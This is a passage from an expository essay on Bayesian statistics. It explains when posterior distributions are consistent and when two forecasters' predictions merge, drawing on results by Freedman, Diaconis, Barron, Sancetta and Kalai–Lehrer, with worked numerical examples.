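Kleijn records one objection, that the construction requires knowing the truth in advance, since the cut-off distributions above are copies of it. Freedman answered in 1965 with a theorem about all combinations of a true distribution and a prior. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that misses the set, and a countable union of such sets is called meagre, or "of the first category". Topologists treat meagre sets as negligible. Freedman proved that the combinations for which the posterior is consistent form a meagre set. He also proved that,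 outside some meagre set of combinations, the posterior never settles. For any open set of distributions, there are arbitrarily large sample sizes at which the posterior can be expected to put nearly all its probability on that set.

This is compatible with Doob's theorem because a meagre set can have probability one. For every prior, the consistent values have prior probability one, yet the consistent combinations of value and prior are topologically rare. Freedman's theorem also doesn't mean that a statistician is likely to pick a bad prior, because a set's topological size doesn't measure how often people choose priors from it. Kleijn concludes only that a frequentist needs a further condition on the prior, and notes that Schwartz had already found one by the time the 1965 result appeared.

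Neither theorem identifies the values at which a given prior succeeds. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, address this gap using algorithmic randomness. Roughly, a value is Schnorr random for a prior if it lies outside every set of prior probability zero that a computer program can enclose by listing ever smaller open sets and computing their probabilities. For coin tossing and the infinite die with a computable prior, they prove that the posterior is consistent at every Schnorr random value, if consistency is judged by neighbourhoods whose prior probability is computable. They also show that, for the infinite die, even this kind of consistency fails for some computable priors and computable true distributions.

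### Tail-free and Dirichlet priors

Freedman's 1963 paper also proposes a remedy, which is to restrict how the prior behaves in the tails. Diaconis and Freedman describe the resulting "tail-free" priors in terms of breaking a stick of length one. The first break removes a random fraction of the stick, and the length of that piece is the probability of 1. The second removes a random fraction of what remains, which gives the probability of 2, and so on, with independent breaks. If each break can fall anywhere and the breaks use up the whole stick, the prior is consistent at every distribution on the integers. A forecaster with definite opinions about the first hundred integers can express them in almost any form and use stick-breaking only for the later ones. Any prior can therefore be approximated, in the sense of weak convergence, by one that is consistent everywhere. Fabius (1964), in *Asymptotic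 Behavior of Bayes' Estimates*, extended most of Freedman's results to distributions on the interval from 0 to 1.

Dirichlet priors are the best-known tail-free priors. Each has a base distribution H, which is the forecaster's initial guess, and a concentration α, which is the number of observations the guess is worth. After n observations, the forecast probability of a set A is

(α H(A) + number of observations in A) / (α + n).

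Suppose a forecaster's initial guess for the infinite die is the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, with α = 10, and 250 of the first 1,000 rolls show a 1. The forecaster then assigns a probability of (7.5 + 250)/1,010, or about 0.255, to rolling a 1 next. This forecaster started from the wrong answer in the counterexample above and has almost entirely abandoned it.

Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, proved that a small change to a tail-free prior can make the posterior inconsistent. The change is to mix the prior with a point mass, which gives one specific distribution positive probability. A mixture of infinitely many Dirichlet priors can also make the posterior inconsistent, but not if their concentrations all stay below some fixed bound.

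### Estimating a centre

The best-known counterexample concerns a much more practical problem, estimating an unknown centre θ from measurements Xᵢ = θ + εᵢ. The errors εᵢ are independent, with an unknown distribution that is symmetric about 0. Diaconis and Freedman give θ a standard normal prior. For the error distribution they use S. R. Dalal's construction, which draws a distribution from a Dirichlet prior and averages it with its mirror image. The Dirichlet prior's base distribution is Cauchy, with density proportional to 1/(1 + x²), which has much heavier tails than a normal density.

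A distribution drawn from a Dirichlet prior is discrete with probability one, so under this prior exact repetitions are certain to occur eventually. Measurements from a continuous distribution never repeat. The posterior therefore has a component that treats every error as a fresh draw from the Cauchy base. (The other component comes from pairs of measurements that lie symmetrically about a possible centre.) For some error distributions the Cauchy component dominates, and the Bayes estimate of θ is then close to a weighted average of possible centres t, with weights

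∏ 1/(1 + (Xᵢ − t)²) ≈ exp(−nH(t)), where H(t) = E log(1 + (X − t)²).

(This H is a function of t, not the base distribution.) For large n, only values of t near a minimum of H matter.

Now suppose that the true centre is 0 and that X is either a or −a, with probability 1/2 each. Then

H(t) = ½ log[(1 + (a − t)²)(1 + (a + t)²)] = ½ log[(1 + a² + t²)² − 4a²t²].

Setting the derivative of the expression in square brackets to zero gives t = 0 or t² = a² − 1. If a is greater than 1, H has a local maximum at the true centre and its minima at ±√(a² − 1).

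With a = 2, the minima are at about ±1.73. H is log 5 at the centre and log 4 at the minima, so the weight at each minimum exceeds the weight at the centre by a factor of roughly (5/4)ⁿ, which is about five billion after 100 measurements. The minimum on the side with more measurements has more weight. Each extra measurement on the right multiplies the weight at 1.73, relative to that at −1.73, by about 14, so a surplus of two gives odds of nearly 200 to 1. As the lead changes, the estimate swings between about 1.73 and −1.73, and it comes near 0 only when the two sides have almost exactly the same number of measurements.

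Two-valued data would repeat, so Diaconis and Freedman smooth this distribution into a continuous density. It is symmetric and infinitely differentiable, vanishes outside a bounded interval, and has three peaks, the highest at the true centre. For large n the estimate is close to one of two wrong values, which are mirror images of each other, each with probability near 1/2. The mean or median of the measurements would find the centre, and so would the Bayes estimate if the error density had a single peak. A normal base distribution would also avoid the problem in the two-valued calculation, because it replaces H(t) by a multiple of E(X − t)² = a² + t², whose only minimum is at 0.

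### "Nobody would ever use a prior like that"

Diaconis and Freedman sum up the Bayesian reaction to the 1963 counterexamples this way, and they grant that Freedman had built those priors to fail. They answer that the priors in the later examples resemble ones that Bayesians recommend. The mixture of a Dirichlet prior and a point mass is similar to the priors Harold Jeffreys proposed for testing hypotheses, which give positive probability to one particular hypothesis. Dalal proposed the prior for the location problem as a practical method. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives the technical treatment of that problem.

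Some critics objected that the three-peaked density lies outside the support of the Dirichlet prior, which produces only discrete distributions. Diaconis and Freedman replied that the prior gives positive probability to every open set of distributions, so the density is in the support by the usual definition. They added that a Dirichlet prior gives probability zero to each individual distribution, so a defender can always find, after the fact, some feature that separates a troublesome distribution from a set of prior probability one.

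Diaconis and Freedman still think that someone who really holds a sharply defined prior should use it, and can ignore failures on a set to which it gives probability zero. But most statisticians have only rough prior information and choose a convenient distribution that matches it. In smooth problems with few parameters, the data soon outweigh the arbitrary details of that choice, but Diaconis and Freedman warn that with very many parameters those details can dominate however much data there is.

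Recent work supports both sides. Bariletto and Walker defend the Bayesian reaction for priors that satisfy Schwartz's divergence condition. Such priors are weakly consistent, but the posterior may still fail to converge to the true density in a stronger sense. The only known example of this failure is Andrew Barron's from 1988, where the true density is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The prior includes densities that alternate between 2 and 0 on very short subintervals. Some of these equal 2 at every data point, so for n data points their likelihood is 2ⁿ times that of the true density. Barron's posterior is consistent at every other density in the model, so the prior had to be designed around the uniform density. Bariletto and Walker prove that, in a broad class of models, any such failure requires a similar match between the prior and the unknown true density.

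Without Schwartz's condition, the mistake is easier to make. In *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, Linero (2026) describes an example he came across as a reviewer. The analyst uses a Dirichlet prior for continuous data and, unsure how much weight the guess H deserves, also puts a prior on the concentration α. Continuous data never repeat, and a large α makes repetitions rare, so larger values of α fit the data better, and they put more weight on the guess. The outcome depends on the tail of the prior on α. With a half-normal prior, which has a light tail, the posterior finds the true distribution. With a half-Cauchy prior, it converges to H, as though there were no data. With an exponential prior, it converges to a mixture of the two. If the rate is 1, Linero's formula gives a weight of about 0.68 to the truth and 0.32 to the guess.

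Suppose two forecasters share the guess H, but one puts the half-normal prior on α and the other the half-Cauchy prior. Both priors have positive density at every α above zero, so the two distributions over sequences of data are absolutely continuous with respect to each other. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, both forecasters are certain that their forecasts will merge. But both are also certain that some value will eventually repeat. If the data come from a continuous distribution other than H, no value ever repeats. One forecaster's predictions then converge to the truth, while the other's converge to H.

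## Diaconis and Freedman, 1986: consistency makes forecasts agree

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies only if at least one forecaster's distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's. This condition often fails in problems with infinitely many parameters. Diaconis and Freedman remark that two Dirichlet priors are usually mutually singular, and Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, make the same point about nonparametric priors in general.

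Suppose two forecasters predict a series of measurements, each using a Dirichlet prior with concentration 10. One starts from the guess that the measurements have a standard normal distribution, and the other starts from a Cauchy distribution. The distance between these guesses is about 0.25. After n measurements, their forecasts of the next one differ by 10/(10 + n) times that distance, which is only about 0.0025 when n is 1,000. But each forecaster is certain that the distinct values, counted once each, will follow their own guess in the long run, so their forecasts of the whole future remain at distance 1 however many measurements they see.

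Diaconis and Freedman's theorem covers pairs like this one. It uses weak merging instead of merging in total variation, and its condition is on a single prior rather than on the relation between two.

### Agreement over a fixed number of observations

Weak merging compares forecasts only through bounded continuous functions of the future observations. Two infinite sequences of coin tosses count as close if they share a long opening stretch, so a continuous function can depend only slightly on tosses in the distant future. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* therefore defines weak convergence for coin tosses as requiring that, for each finite run of outcomes, the difference between the two forecasters' probabilities goes to zero. This criterion does not require them to agree on the probability that the long-run share of heads is rational, because no opening stretch affects whether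 it is.

How much the forecasters disagree depends on how far ahead they look. After the simulated run of 600 tosses, the sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts are 0.011 apart for the next toss, about 0.03 apart for the next 10, 0.09 for the next 100, 0.18 for the next 1,000 and 0.23 for the whole future. Weak merging requires the forecasts for any fixed number of future tosses to converge as data accumulate. Merging in total variation over the whole future requires them to converge for every number of tosses at once.

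*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites a related result by Lehrer and Smorodinsky that if the total variation distance between one-step forecasts goes to zero with probability one, so does the distance between forecasts of the next d observations, for any fixed d. Game theorists call this property "weak merging". Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando also use the term in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025). For coin tosses, weak merging gives the same kind of agreement as Diaconis and Freedman's notion, but for measurements on a continuous scale the two can differ.

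Diaconis and Freedman also warn that several natural definitions of weak merging are not equivalent. Suppose that at stage n one forecaster is certain that the next observation will be n, and the other is certain that it will be n + 1/n. The two values get closer as n grows, so the forecasts merge according to the usual metrics for weak convergence. But some continuous function equals 1 at n and 0 at n + 1/n for every n ≥ 2, so its averages under the two forecasts differ by 1 at each of these stages. Diaconis and Freedman adopt a definition at least as strict as all of these. The choice doesn't affect their theorem, because in the proof both forecasts converge to the same limit, and such forecasts merge under every definition.

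### The theorem

Suppose that the observations are independent draws from P_θ and that different values of θ give different distributions. Let μ and ν be two forecasters' priors, and let μₙ and νₙ be their posteriors after n observations. Forecaster ν is certain of an event if it has probability one when θ comes from ν and the data then come from P_θ. Diaconis and Freedman proved that the following statements are equivalent:

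1. The prior μ is consistent at every θ.
2. For every prior ν, forecaster ν is certain that μₙ and νₙ will merge weakly.

Now suppose also that P_θ varies continuously with θ and that θ varies continuously with P_θ, where distributions are close in the sense of weak convergence. Then a third statement is equivalent to the other two:

3. For every prior ν, forecaster ν is certain that the two whole-future forecasts will merge weakly.

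Theorem 3 in their main text is the equivalence of the first and third statements, and Theorem A.1 in the appendix is the fuller version.

The certainty belongs to forecaster ν. Ben's uniform prior is consistent at every bias, so a forecaster who is certain that the coin has θ = 0.30 can be certain that Ben's forecasts will converge to 0.30, and one who is certain of 0.75 can be certain that they will converge to 0.75. At most one of these two forecasters is right, and their own forecasts never approach each other. Each can be certain of merging with Ben without merging with the other, because they expect different data.

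The second and third statements don't mention a true parameter. Diaconis and Freedman wanted to give subjectivists a reason to care about consistency, and the theorem restates it as a property that subjectivists can recognise. Petrone and colleagues draw the practical consequence that, if μ is consistent, every other Bayesian is sure that the two posterior means of any bounded continuous function of θ will eventually agree.

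### From consistency to agreement

Suppose μ is consistent at every θ, and let ν be any second prior. Draw θ from ν and then the data from P_θ. For each fixed θ, the posterior μₙ concentrates around θ with probability one. Averaging over ν leaves that probability at one, so forecaster ν is certain that μₙ will concentrate around the true θ.

By Doob's theorem, forecaster ν is also certain that νₙ will do so. Both posteriors therefore converge weakly to the distribution that puts all its probability on θ, so they merge, which proves the second statement.

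The third statement requires a step from posteriors to forecasts. Take a bounded continuous function f of the future observations, and let g(θ) be its average when the observations come from P_θ. If f is 1 when the next two tosses are both heads and 0 otherwise, for example, then g(θ) = θ². Because P_θ varies continuously with θ, g is continuous too. Forecaster μ's average of f is

∫ g(θ) dμₙ(θ),

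which converges to the value of g at the true θ, because μₙ concentrates there. Forecaster ν's average converges to the same number, so the difference between the two averages goes to zero. Diaconis and Freedman show that checking a countable list of functions is enough, so the exceptional data sequences for all of them together still have probability zero.

The argument also covers a prior μ that is consistent at some values of θ but not at others. Since νₙ concentrates around θ either way, the two posteriors merge exactly when μₙ does too. Forecaster ν's probability of merging is therefore the probability that ν assigns to the values at which μ is consistent. This probability is again 1/2 when ν is the full-range forecaster and μ is the half-range forecaster.

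Petrone and colleagues point out that the proof uses only the consistency of μₙ. Since μₙ need not come from Bayes' rule with a fixed prior, the theorem also applies to a forecaster who first tunes the prior to the data.

### From agreement back to consistency

For the converse, suppose that any other forecaster is certain that their posterior will merge with μ's. For any value θ₀, let ν be a forecaster who is already certain that θ = θ₀. Then νₙ always puts all its probability on θ₀, and this forecaster expects data from P_θ₀. Since the posteriors merge, μₙ must converge to the point distribution at θ₀ with probability one when the data come from P_θ₀, which is what consistency at θ₀ means. This holds for every θ₀, so μ is consistent everywhere.

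If only the forecasts are known to merge, the proof must also deduce from them how the posteriors behave. The forecast of the next toss is not enough for this. A posterior that puts probability 1/2 on θ = 0.3 and 1/2 on θ = 1 gives heads a probability of 0.65, and so does a posterior concentrated at 0.65. The two posteriors differ in the probability they give to two heads in a row, which is the posterior mean of θ². It is 0.545 for the divided posterior and 0.4225 for the concentrated one. If the forecast probabilities of one head and of two heads converge to θ₀ and θ₀², then the posterior mean converges to θ₀ and the posterior variance goes to zero, so the posterior concentrates at θ₀.

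For general models, Diaconis and Freedman prove that the distribution over θ and the whole-future forecast determine each other, and that each varies continuously with the other. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that different distributions over θ give different whole-future forecasts.

By the converse, every example of inconsistency is also an example of expected disagreement. Someone who is certain that the infinite die follows the geometric distribution with parameter 1/4 expects never to agree with a forecaster who uses Freedman's badly behaved prior. Similarly, someone who is certain of the three-peaked error density in the location problem expects never to agree with a forecaster who uses Dalal's prior.

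The disagreement doesn't depend on complete certainty, so a subjectivist can't dismiss it by replying that there is no need to satisfy people who are certain in advance. Anyone who gives a troublesome value a probability of 0.01 gives lasting disagreement a probability of at least 0.01. Someone who gives probability zero to the whole set of troublesome values remains certain of merging. An inconsistent prior is therefore a barrier to agreement only with people who think the values at which it fails might be true.

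### Two consistent posteriors and one true value

The same reasoning applies when the data come from a fixed true value θ₀. Suppose both posteriors are consistent at θ₀, and P_θ converges weakly to P_θ₀ as θ approaches θ₀. Then each forecaster's average of f converges to g(θ₀), so both forecasts of the whole future converge weakly to the true distribution of the future observations. The two forecasts therefore merge weakly, with probability one under the true distribution.

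This corollary covers the sceptic and the optimist when the coin has a fixed bias of 0.65, a case that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover. It does not require absolute continuity, and the priors may be inconsistent at other values of θ. The observations must be independent, because with dependent data the forecast depends directly on the past as well as on θ.

Two forecasters can agree without being consistent. If both use Freedman's badly behaved prior, they agree at every stage but become certain of the wrong distribution. Diaconis and Freedman can infer consistency from merging only because they require merging with every other forecaster, including the one who already has the right answer.

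### The next observation in total variation

The corollary becomes stronger for one-step forecasts if P_θ approaches P_θ₀ in total variation as θ approaches θ₀. A forecast is an average of the distributions P_θ, so its distance from the truth is no larger than the average of their distances:

d(∫ P_θ dμₙ(θ), P_θ₀) ≤ ∫ d(P_θ, P_θ₀) dμₙ(θ).

Given ε > 0, let U be a neighbourhood of θ₀ in which d(P_θ, P_θ₀) is below ε. The right-hand side is at most ε plus the posterior probability outside U. That probability goes to zero and ε is arbitrary, so the one-step forecast converges to the truth in total variation. If this holds for both forecasters, their one-step forecasts merge in total variation by the triangle inequality. A coin meets the condition, because the distance between one toss of a θ-coin and one toss of a θ₀-coin is |θ − θ₀|.

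*Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) proves a version of this result for forecasting an outcome from known features. The posterior is over joint distributions of features and outcomes, and it concentrates around some distribution p*. Let δₙ be the posterior average of the total variation distance from p*. The forecast of the outcome is then within 2δₙ of the forecast p* would give, on average over the features, so two forecasts that both meet this bound are within 4δₙ of each other on average. Since p* need not be the distribution that generated the data, the two forecasts can agree and both be wrong.

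If P_θ varies continuously only in the weak sense, one-step forecasts can merge weakly and still be far apart in total variation. Suppose the measurements are standard normal. One forecaster knows that they are normal with variance 1 and has a normal prior for the mean. Another uses a Dirichlet prior with concentration 10. Both posteriors are consistent, and the forecasters eventually give any interval nearly the same probability. But after 1,000 measurements, the Dirichlet forecaster gives probability 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99, to the event that the next measurement repeats an earlier one, while the other forecaster gives it probability zero. The total variation distance between their one-step forecasts is therefore at least 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the data accumulate.

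For the whole future, continuity in total variation fails even for a coin. The distance between k tosses of a θ-coin and k tosses of a θ₀-coin is at most k|θ − θ₀|, which goes to zero as θ approaches θ₀. For infinitely many tosses, the distance is 1 unless θ = θ₀. The average distance on the right-hand side of the inequality is then 1 − μₙ({θ₀}), where μₙ({θ₀}) is the posterior probability of the exact value θ₀. The left-hand side is equally large, because the true distribution gives probability 1 to the long-run share of heads being θ₀, and the forecaster gives it probability μₙ({θ₀}). Whole-future forecasts therefore converge to the truth in total variation only if μₙ({θ₀}) goes to one.

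No forecaster can achieve this for every coin, as Ryabko (2020) explains in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*. The forecaster would have to give positive probability to each of uncountably many biases, which no probability distribution can do.

### Rational biases against all biases

Ada, whose prior covers only rational biases, and Ben, whose prior is uniform, show how much the two standards can differ. After k heads in n tosses, Ben's forecast of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose Ada lists the fractions by denominator (1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on) and gives them prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the coin's bias is again 0.65, or 13/20, it is the 125th fraction on her list, so its prior probability is 2⁻¹²⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁸.

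Ryabko has a bound that explains how Ada learns in spite of this. Let p be the true bias, and let q be any fraction on her list, with prior probability w. Over the first n tosses, the expected average Kullback–Leibler divergence of her forecasts from the truth is at most

log(1/w)/n + KL(p, q),

where KL(p, q) is the divergence for a single toss. The low prior probability of a fraction is a one-time cost, and its share per toss shrinks as n grows. A poor fit costs the same amount on every toss. Simple fractions therefore dominate Ada's posterior at first, and closer approximations with larger denominators replace them later.

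In a typical run, Ada soon becomes nearly certain that the bias is 2/3 (so her forecast of heads is off by 0.017), and she stays so until about 80,000 tosses. She then switches to 9/14 (off by 0.007), to 11/17 after about 220,000 tosses (off by 0.003), and to the correct value, 13/20, after about 1.3 million, when her error is almost zero. Ben's forecast approaches 0.65 more smoothly, with a typical error of about 0.002 after 80,000 tosses. If the bias were irrational, Ada would keep switching forever, but her errors would still shrink to zero. Their one-step forecasts merge whatever the bias is, and so do their forecasts of any fixed number of tosses.

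Their whole-future forecasts nevertheless remain at total variation distance 1 from each other, because Ada gives probability 1 to a rational long-run share of heads and Ben gives it probability 0. For the 0.65-coin, Ada's forecasts converge to the truth in total variation, since her posterior probability that the bias is exactly 13/20 goes to 1, while Ben's remain at distance 1 from the truth. For a coin with an irrational bias, both forecasters' whole-future forecasts remain at distance 1 from the truth.

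A bettor can nevertheless gather evidence against one of the two forecasters. In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, a bettor starts with one unit of play money against each forecaster and trades tickets on future outcomes at that forecaster's prices, without going into debt. A large profit discredits the forecaster. Vovk proves that the bettor has a strategy which ensures that either the whole-future forecasts merge in total variation or the bettor's capital against at least one forecaster grows without limit. Ada's and Ben's forecasts never merge in this sense, so the strategy must discredit at least one of them.

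For the 0.65-coin, that forecaster is Ben. A bettor can bet against him simply by spreading the money over the possible outcomes in proportion to Ada's probabilities. The bettor's capital is then the probability that Ada gave to the observed tosses divided by the probability that Ben gave to them. Once Ada has settled on 13/20, this ratio grows roughly as √n. But it includes the factor of 2⁻¹²⁵, so the bettor needs more than 10⁷⁵ tosses to recover the original stake. Total variation distance reflects a difference that someone could exploit in principle, but weak merging is a much better guide to how Ada and Ben would bet on anything they could observe in their lifetimes.

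### Why the theorem needs continuity

A posterior can find the right parameter while the forecasts stay wrong, if P_θ jumps at that parameter. Diaconis and Freedman illustrate this with a coin. In one version of their example, the parameter t lies between 0 and 1, and the probability of heads is

- t/2 if t is below 1/2,
- 1/2 if t equals 1/2,
- (1 + t)/2 if t is above 1/2.

Different values of t give coins with different probabilities of heads. The probability is near 1/4 for t just below 1/2 and near 3/4 for t just above 1/2. Only t = 1/2 gives a fair coin.

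Suppose that forecaster μ has a uniform prior for t and that the coin is fair. The prior gives t = 1/2 probability zero, so the posterior puts all its probability on unfair coins. About half the tosses land heads, so the unfair coins that fit best are those with a probability of heads closest to 1/2. Their probability of heads is close to 1/4 or 3/4, and in both cases t is close to 1/2. The posterior therefore concentrates around t = 1/2, and μ is consistent there. It is also consistent at every other t, where the probability of heads varies continuously.

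The forecast depends on which side of 1/2 has more of the posterior probability. Let D be the number of heads minus the number of tails. A 3/4-coin gives the observed tosses 3ᴰ times the probability that a 1/4-coin gives them, so the forecast of heads is approximately

(1/4 + 3/4 × 3ᴰ) / (1 + 3ᴰ).

The forecast probability of heads is 1/2 if heads and tails are level, 0.70 if heads are ahead by two, and 0.74 if they are ahead by four. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, either heads or tails is typically ahead by around 100, so the forecast is almost always very close to 1/4 or 3/4, and it switches between them whenever the lead does. Someone who is certain that t = 1/2 forecasts 1/2 at every toss. The two forecasters' posteriors merge, but their one-step forecasts are nearly always about 1/4 apart.

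In another of Diaconis and Freedman's examples, the forecasts merge although the posterior is inconsistent. Let θ be an angle of at least 0 and less than 360 degrees, and let each observation be the exact direction of a pointer set at that angle. The first observation reveals the direction, so everyone should forecast that same direction from then on. But a uniform prior gives the direction at 0 degrees probability zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine a posterior after someone observes it. Diaconis and Freedman say they use this freedom "maliciously". After n observations of it, their forecaster is certain of an angle that falls short of 360 degrees by an amount proportional to 1/n.

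An angle of 359.9 degrees is far from 0 on a scale that runs from 0 to 360, so the posterior is inconsistent at 0. But a pointer at 359.9 degrees points in almost the same direction as one at 0, so the forecasts converge weakly to the truth and merge weakly with everyone else's. In total variation, their distance from the truth stays at 1, because the forecaster is always certain of a slightly different direction. The map from θ to P_θ is continuous, but its inverse is not, because a tiny change of direction can move the angle from 0 to nearly 360.

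Schwartz's family of uniform distributions has a similar gap between the values 1 and 2. In that example, the inconsistent posterior follows directly from Bayes' rule, and the forecasts converge to the truth even in total variation.

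## Agreement on the next observation under weaker conditions, from 1988

Schwartz's forecaster predicts the data correctly without identifying the parameter. This can happen because a forecast is an average over parameter values, and the average can be right even when most of the forecasts in it are wrong. Information theory can be used to bound the errors of one-step forecasts directly, without determining where the posterior concentrates.

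### A limited budget for errors

Let Q be the process that generates the data, and suppose that a forecaster's distribution P is a mixture that gives Q weight w:

P = wQ + (1 − w)R,

where R is any other distribution. P then gives every finite history at least w times the probability that Q gives it. The probability of a history is the product of the one-step probabilities along the way, so taking logarithms gives

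Σ log [Q(xᵢ | past) / P(xᵢ | past)] ≤ log(1/w).

We now average both sides over data from Q. Given the past, the expected value of each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P's one-step forecast from Q's. The expected divergences therefore sum to at most log(1/w), for any number of observations and any dependence among them.

If w is 1/1000, the sum is at most 6.9. Pinsker's inequality, 2d² ≤ KL, then limits the expected sum of the squared one-step errors, measured in total variation distance, to 3.45. Each step with an error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 345. The bound doesn't determine when they occur. A weight of one in a million only doubles this bound, to 691, because it depends on the logarithm of the weight.

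Since the expected sum is finite, the sum is finite with probability one, so the one-step errors go to zero. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem already implies this, as well as merging over the whole future, but it gives no numerical bound. The bound here also applies to a pair of forecasters. If each gives the true process a weight of 1/1000, the triangle inequality implies that their one-step forecasts differ by more than 0.1 on at most about 1,380 steps, on average.

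### Prior probability near the truth

A prior with a density gives weight zero to every single coin, so log(1/w) is infinite and the bound is useless as it stands. But the forecaster can borrow weight from the neighbours of the true process. Sancetta (2007), in *Universality of Bayesian Predictions*, states the resulting bound and traces its main condition to work by Andrew Barron from 1988 and 1998. Let B be a set of processes with prior probability w(B), and suppose that over n steps the expected total divergence of each of them from the truth is at most δ. Then the expected total divergence of the one-step forecasts is at most

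δ + log(1/w(B)).

Ryabko's bound for Ada is the case in which B contains a single fraction. The proof of the general bound treats the average of the processes in B as a single process, which has weight w(B) in the forecaster's mixture. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the divergence of this averaged process from the truth is at most δ. The rest of the argument is the same as before.

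For independent observations, B can be the set of parameter values within a divergence of ε from the truth. Then δ is nε, and the average divergence per step is at most ε + log(1/w(B))/n. If the prior gives positive probability to every such neighbourhood, the second term goes to zero as n grows, and since ε is arbitrary, so does the average. This requirement on the prior is Schwartz's condition on divergence, but the result does not need her condition on tests.

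For Ben's uniform prior and the 0.65-coin, the best choice of B is an interval around 0.65 that narrows like 1/√n. The total divergence is then at most about 4.0 over the first 1,000 tosses and 7.5 over the first million. The total grows without limit, but the bound on the average divergence per toss falls from 0.004 to 0.0000075.

The data need not be independent. Sancetta's example is a series in which each value is θ times the previous one plus a random shock. If θ is below 1, the series keeps returning towards zero, and if θ is 1, it wanders without limit. The Bayesian forecast satisfies the same bound in both cases, although estimation theory usually treats them separately. Sancetta also shows that, under mild conditions on the losses, someone who chooses actions using these forecasts does as well, on average in the long run, as someone who knows θ.

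### Barron's counterexample

Barron's example with densities that jump between 0 and 2 satisfies the condition on the prior, but its posterior is inconsistent. *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (Barron, Schervish and Wasserman, 1999) works through a version in which the data are uniform between 0 and 1 and the prior splits its probability equally between smooth densities and jagged ones.

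The smooth densities are indexed by a number θ between 0 and 1, which equals the density's divergence from the uniform density. The prior density of θ is proportional to exp(−1/θ), so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive probability, but values of θ below 0.01 have a total probability of less than e⁻¹⁰⁰.

For each N, the interval is divided into 2N² equal cells. Each jagged density equals 2 on half of the cells and 0 on the others, and there is one such density for every way of choosing the half. The prior gives each N a total weight proportional to 1/N² and divides it equally among the densities with that N.

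After n observations, if N is at least n, a share of roughly 2⁻ⁿ of the jagged densities equal 2 at every observation, and each of these has a likelihood of 2ⁿ. The two factors nearly cancel, so the average likelihood of the jagged half shrinks only about as fast as 1/n. For the smooth half, the low prior density near θ = 0 contributes a factor of exp(−1/θ), and the misfit of larger values of θ contributes about exp(−nθ). Their product is at most exp(−2√n). Random variation in the data can raise the likelihood above this, but with probability one there are infinitely many times when it doesn't. If n = 1,000 is such a time, the posterior odds in favour of the jagged half are more than 10²² to 1.

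So the posterior becomes almost certain, again and again, that the density is jagged, although every jagged density is at total variation distance 1/2 from the truth. The posterior is still weakly consistent, because a density that jumps up and down on tiny cells gives any ordinary interval almost the right probability.

The posterior also predicts the next observation very well, although it gets the shape of the density wrong. If N = 1,000 and 1,000 observations fall in different cells out of the two million, all the jagged densities that fit the data equal 2 on the occupied cells. They differ on the other cells, where their average is 0.9995, so the averaged forecast is only 0.0005 from the uniform distribution.

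As a remedy, Barron and colleagues show that if the prior probability of very rough densities is exponentially small in n, in a sense they make precise, the posterior concentrates around the true density in total variation. The one-step forecasts then converge to the truth with probability one, not just on average.

### What an average leaves open

Without some such extra condition, an average error that goes to zero allows large errors to continue forever, provided they become rare. Suppose a coin always lands heads. A forecaster is certain of heads on every toss except tosses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which she thinks are independent and fair. This amounts to a prior over all the ways those special tosses might land. The sequences that agree with the truth for the first n tosses have enough prior probability for the average bound to go to zero. But her forecast is wrong by 1/2 on every special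 toss, which happens 10 times in the first 1,000 tosses and 20 times in the first million.

The bound is also an expectation over possible data. Sancetta notes that his method shows that the average error becomes small with high probability, but not that it converges on almost every sequence, as one would want when judging a forecaster by a single record.

### Learning to predict an opponent

Game theorists had a practical reason to study one-step forecasts. In a repeated game, the same players choose actions at each stage and observe what the others did. Their strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) asked whether players who start with different beliefs about one another would learn to play a Nash equilibrium. They assumed that each player's beliefs are compatible,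 in the sense of absolute continuity, with the strategies the others actually use. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, every player's forecasts of the game then become accurate. Since each player chooses a best response to those forecasts, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

This uses more than the players need. Suppose a player values a payoff at 90% of the same payoff one stage earlier. Payoffs more than 50 stages ahead then make up about 0.5% of the total value, so a player who forecasts the next 50 stages accurately gains little from knowing more. Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and strong merging of opinions*, therefore introduced one-step merging, which extends to any fixed number of stages. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, reports that one-step merging is enough for learning to play a Nash equilibrium.

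Sorin (1999) points out in *Merging, Reputation, and Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* that one-step merging, unlike merging over the whole future, depends on how the information arrives. Ben's forecast of the next toss of a 0.65-coin converges to the truth when he sees the tosses one at a time. If he instead sees them in batches, each as large as all the previous ones together, his "next observation" is a whole batch. The error in his estimate of the bias after n tosses shrinks like 1/√n, but the next batch of n tosses is long enough to reveal an error of that size, so the distance between his forecast and the truth never falls much below 0.17.

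Some results about discounted games need a limit on the number of bad forecasts as well as eventual accuracy. For example, a seller deals with a new buyer at every stage, and every buyer gives prior probability 1/1000 to the hypothesis that the seller is always honest. If the seller is in fact always honest, the probability that the buyers had given to the record so far never falls below 1/1000. That probability falls by more than half each time they think honesty at the next stage is less likely than not, so this can happen at most nine times. A patient seller can accept nine lost sales in order to gain a reputation.

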